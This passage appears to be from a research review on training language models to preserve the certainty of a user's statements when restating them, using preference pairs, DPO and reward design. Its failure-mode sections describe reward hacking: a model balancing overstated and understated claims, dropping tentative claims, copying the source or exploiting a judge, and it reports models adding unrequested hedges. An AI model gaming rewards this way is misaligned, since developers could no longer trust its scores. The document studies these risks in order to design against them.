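D is how certain each claim sounds, and C is how consistently the model gives that answer. The vertical bars mean the size of the gap counts but not its direction. These scores were averaged across levels of confidence, so 0.5 meant the hedges were unrelated to the model's confidence and 1 meant a perfect match.

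Training raised the score of OLMo2 (13B) from 0.52 to 0.78, while a prompt asking for hedges raised it only to 0.58. The trained model scored almost as well on two other sets of questions, and its accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. Training on a few thousand questions can therefore teach a model to choose hedges that match a target level of certainty. For restatements, the target would have to be the certainty of the user's message, and nobody has tested that.

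### Preference pairs that differ only in certainty

Supervised examples show a model what to write but not what to avoid. A preference pair does both, because it contains a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. To teach a model about certainty, the two answers should differ in nothing else:

| Source | Preferred restatement | Rejected restatement |
|---|---|---|
| I think the new pills might be giving my dad headaches. | In your view, the new tablets might be causing your dad's headaches. | In your view, the new tablets are causing your dad's headaches. |
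| I think the new pills are giving my dad headaches. | In your view, the new tablets are causing your dad's headaches. | In your view, the new tablets might be causing your dad's headaches. |
| He had two last week. | Your dad had two headaches last week. | Your dad may have had two headaches last week. |

The first two rows use the same two restatements with the preference reversed. A model trained only on pairs like the first could learn to prefer "might" whatever the user wrote. When it is trained on both kinds of pair, it has to compare the restatements with the user's own words.

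Belem and colleagues tested their judge on control sets of edits that typically change three or four words to lower the certainty and two to raise it. The researchers agreed well on which edits raised or lowered certainty (κ about 0.74) but poorly on which versions were equally certain (κ about 0.22), so preference pairs may be easier to label reliably than supervised examples.

Developers couldn't use the control sets as they are, though. The faithful version in each pair would be the original sentence, so a model trained to prefer it would learn to copy. Developers would need to paraphrase each source, check that the paraphrase was faithful, and then edit it.

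A common way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. For each pair, it calculates

g = log(p⁺ / p₀⁺) − log(p⁻ / p₀⁻)

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the model gives to the preferred and rejected answers, and p₀⁺ and p₀⁻ are the probabilities before training. Training adjusts the model to increase g. If the answers begin with the same words, the probabilities of those words cancel out, so the training signal comes from the choice between "might be" and "are" and from what follows.

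Because g depends only on a difference, it can grow while the probabilities of both answers fall, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster. The model could then start to favor a third wording that nobody checked. Continuing to train on supervised examples at the same time should reduce this risk.

The most relevant result comes from Zahraei and colleagues, who used direct preference optimization (DPO) to make a model's summaries more faithful to claims the model rejects. They rebuilt the preference pairs so that faithful summaries of those claims were the preferred answers, then repeated only the DPO stage. The gap in faithfulness between claims the model accepted and claims it rejected fell from 21.6 to 10.7 percentage points. The documents stated their claims firmly, so the result does not show whether DPO would help a model keep hedges such as "might".

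Their work also shows why the answers in a pair should be so similar. They wrote pairs from templates, matched for length, style and fluency, and tested a public reward model on them. The reward model preferred the faithful answer in 78.6 percent of pairs on health misinformation, social bias and similar topics. When they used real model outputs, that preference disappeared, apparently because many of the unfaithful summaries were well written. A model trained on mismatched pairs could learn to write more fluently instead of more faithfully.

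*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) applied DPO to a different kind of text, training models to score better on measures of how faithful their written reasoning is. DPO improved the target measure in 29 of 30 setups, compared with 26 for supervised training. Improving one measure did not consistently improve another, so a model trained to keep hedges might still drop attributions.

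### A reward for meaning and certainty

In reinforcement learning, developers could score a model's own restatements with a reward of this form:

R = M − λ × average of |δ|

M measures how well the restatement preserves the meaning, from 0 to 1. δ is the change in certainty for each claim, and λ sets how heavily these changes count. The pairwise judge's rescaled scores could substitute for δ.

The penalty has to use the size of each change. If it used the average δ, a model could avoid it by making half its claims too strong and half too weak. The table compares three models that each restate four claims, with M at 0.9 and λ at 1.

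| | δ for the four claims | Average δ | Average size of δ | Reward if the average δ is penalized | Reward if each change is penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Model B | +0.4, +0.4, −0.4, −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Model C | +0.4, 0, 0, 0 | +0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If training penalizes the average δ, Model B gets as much reward as Model A despite changing every claim, and more than Model C, which changes only one. If training penalizes each change separately, Model B gets the least reward. Averaging can also hide changes within a single message. "The new pills are giving your dad headaches, and he may have had two last week" strengthens one claim and weakens the other, so its average δ could be close to zero.

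M also matters because a model can avoid the certainty penalty by leaving out every tentative claim, since an omitted claim has no δ. In the ablation in *RLDE* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for document editing, an editor trained without a penalty for losing meaning cut texts to 55 percent of their length and kept 62 percent of their meaning by the study's measure. With the full reward, which included penalties for changes in meaning and length, the editor kept 97 percent of the length and 93 percent of the meaning, but readability improved by 10.1 points instead of 14.2.

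*SUMONE* (2026) describes a reward for training a model to summarize an agent's memory. An LLM judge compares parts of the history, reconstructed from the summary, with the originals. It scores how much of the reconstruction the original supports (precision) and how much of the original the reconstruction recovers (recall). The reward is the sum of these scores minus a length penalty. Rewarding recall would discourage a model from omitting the father's headaches, but the length penalty could encourage it to drop "I think" and "might" unless the judge lowered the score for their loss. A separate penalty for inflating certainty would encourage the model to keep those words.

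Scoring each edit could also help a model learn which change caused the problem. *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward that combines a score for individual edits with one for the whole edited argument. A developer could add a certainty check to the score for individual edits, which would penalize changing "might be" to "are" but not "pills" to "tablets".

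### Whose certainty should the model express?

Much of the related work trains models to state how confident they are in their own answers. *LoVeC* (2025) does this for long answers, using reinforcement learning. According to the paper, Band and colleagues proposed "linguistic calibration" for such answers in 2024, an approach that put expressions like "I believe" or "I am 70% uncertain" into the text. A later method, LoGU, used DPO to train models to mark uncertain claims. For short answers, *LoVeC* reports that reinforcement-learning methods such as RewardingDoubt and SaySelf outperformed supervised ones such as R-tuning.

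Training a model to hedge whatever it doubts could reduce overconfident answers but make restatements worse. The model might turn a user's "I'm certain it's the pills" into "You think it's possibly the pills." To prevent this, the training data could pair each message with two separate tasks, restating what the user said and judging whether the claim is true.

Another approach replaces a doubtful claim with a vaguer one that is more likely to be true. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) give the example of a model that is unsure which US city is the largest and can answer "a coastal city" instead of "possibly Los Angeles". Their method groups the model's sampled answers into increasingly large sets, then has a model write a claim that covers each set. They also trained a rewriter to make claims less specific on request. By answering less specifically, a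 7-billion-parameter model was more accurate than GPT-4o on a difficult set of questions.

That trade would be a mistake in a restatement. "Something is giving your dad headaches" is safer than "The new pills are giving your dad headaches", but it leaves out the suspicion the user wanted to pass on. A reward based only on whether restatements were true could teach a model to write this way. M should therefore penalize lost detail as well as invented detail.

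### What could go wrong?

**The judge could prefer confident text.** In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma model to argue about moral dilemmas, using the model itself to judge which arguments were better. The share of indirect, hedged replies to a separate set of everyday advice posts then fell from 25.5 to 6.2 percent by the model's own scoring. It fell by 10.6 points when scored by a larger judge that had not had this training. The trained model's accuracy at matching fables to their morals also fell, from 56.5 to 53.4 percent, so it had not become a better judge of morals.

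The judge changed during training too. It contradicted itself or called a tie on 33.5 percent of a set of human-rated argument pairs before training and on 47.3 percent afterwards. A developer should therefore keep the judge fixed while the other model trains, and use a different judge and human readers for the final test. The test should also include some pairs known to be changed and some known to be unchanged. If the training judge's scores keep improving but the other judge's and the readers' do not, the model has probably learned to exploit the training judge.

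Using several measures to build the training data might make such exploitation harder. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) does this for factual errors, then trains on the resulting pairs with DPO. Removing confident wording before scoring might also help. *TIGER* (2026), a method for generating research ideas, has a model rewrite each idea in restrained language and remove unsupported certainty. For restatements, this could help a judge score M without being swayed by style, but the certainty check would still need the original wording.

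**The model could copy the source.** A copy has a δ of zero and preserves all the meaning, so it would earn almost the highest possible reward. Filtering supervised examples with the judge could make this worse, because the judge is more likely to rate two texts as equal when they barely differ. To detect copying, an evaluation should measure how many words each restatement shares with its source. It should also include tasks in which a copy would fail, such as cutting a message to half its length or explaining it to a child. Keeping the source's hedge, such as "might", should still count as a success, because the same word is often the best paraphrase.

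**The model could hedge everything.** Some recent models already add unnecessary doubt in response to certain prompts. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to revise paragraphs from computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review. GPT-6-astra softened 38 percent of the claims and retracted another 7.9 percent, while Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12 percent. When the prompt asked only for polishing, none of the models added unsupported qualifications.

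Some of that caution was useful. Two readers who checked GPT-6-astra's retractions against the full papers found most of them warranted. But of 60 qualifications that three models added, both readers called 36 redundant. When another model removed only the qualifications, two AI reviewers' overall scores still fell by an average of 0.82 points out of 10. AI reviewers in other studies have scored hedged papers lower, but this result means a developer can't assume that a judge's bias always favours confidence.

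A test can detect over-hedging only if it includes claims that should stay firm. Du and colleagues' clinical test set has levels for conditions that are definitely absent, probable, possible or unresolved, and for those a doctor only wants to check, but none for conditions that are definitely present. They suggest fine-tuning models on it, but a model trained only on these examples would never see a firm diagnosis that it should leave firm. Both the training and test sets should include such statements, and the results should report weakened claims separately. The prompts should also vary, because the same model may preserve certainty when asked to polish a text but change it when asked to check the text.

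**The text could become harder to read.** Four doctoral students rated ease of reading on a seven-point scale. They gave GPT-6-astra's polished paragraphs 5.75 and versions in which the model had addressed a reviewer's likely concerns 5.05. They answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions, so the questions could not show whether the extra qualifications had confused anyone. For restatements, a better test would be to ask readers how sure the original speaker was, then compare their answers with the speaker's own.

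Training a model to write more complete text can make the text slightly harder to read. *Simplifications are Absolutists* (2025) used DPO to teach Llama 3.1 (8B) to cover more of a word's meanings in simple definitions. Completeness rose by 25.5 percentage points, but the definitions became about one school grade harder to read. Evaluators could accept that in a medical record but not in a text message.

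**Success on scientific sentences might not carry over to chat.** A user's message may contain a polite "I think", a typing error, a joke, or a doubt that only becomes clear in later messages. Sentences from papers and X-ray reports contain few of these, and a model trained on them could learn the usual hedges without learning to follow a person's meaning. The improvements that Eikema and colleagues found did carry over to new questions, but those were also short and factual.

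The final test should therefore use real messages, as in the experiment proposed for chat users. It should cover replies, edited drafts and memory notes separately, and include some messages in other languages and some on topics left out of the training data. It should also compare the trained model with a copy that lacks this training but is instructed to preserve certainty. If training improves results on scientific findings but does no better than the instruction on users' messages, it has not solved the problem for chat.
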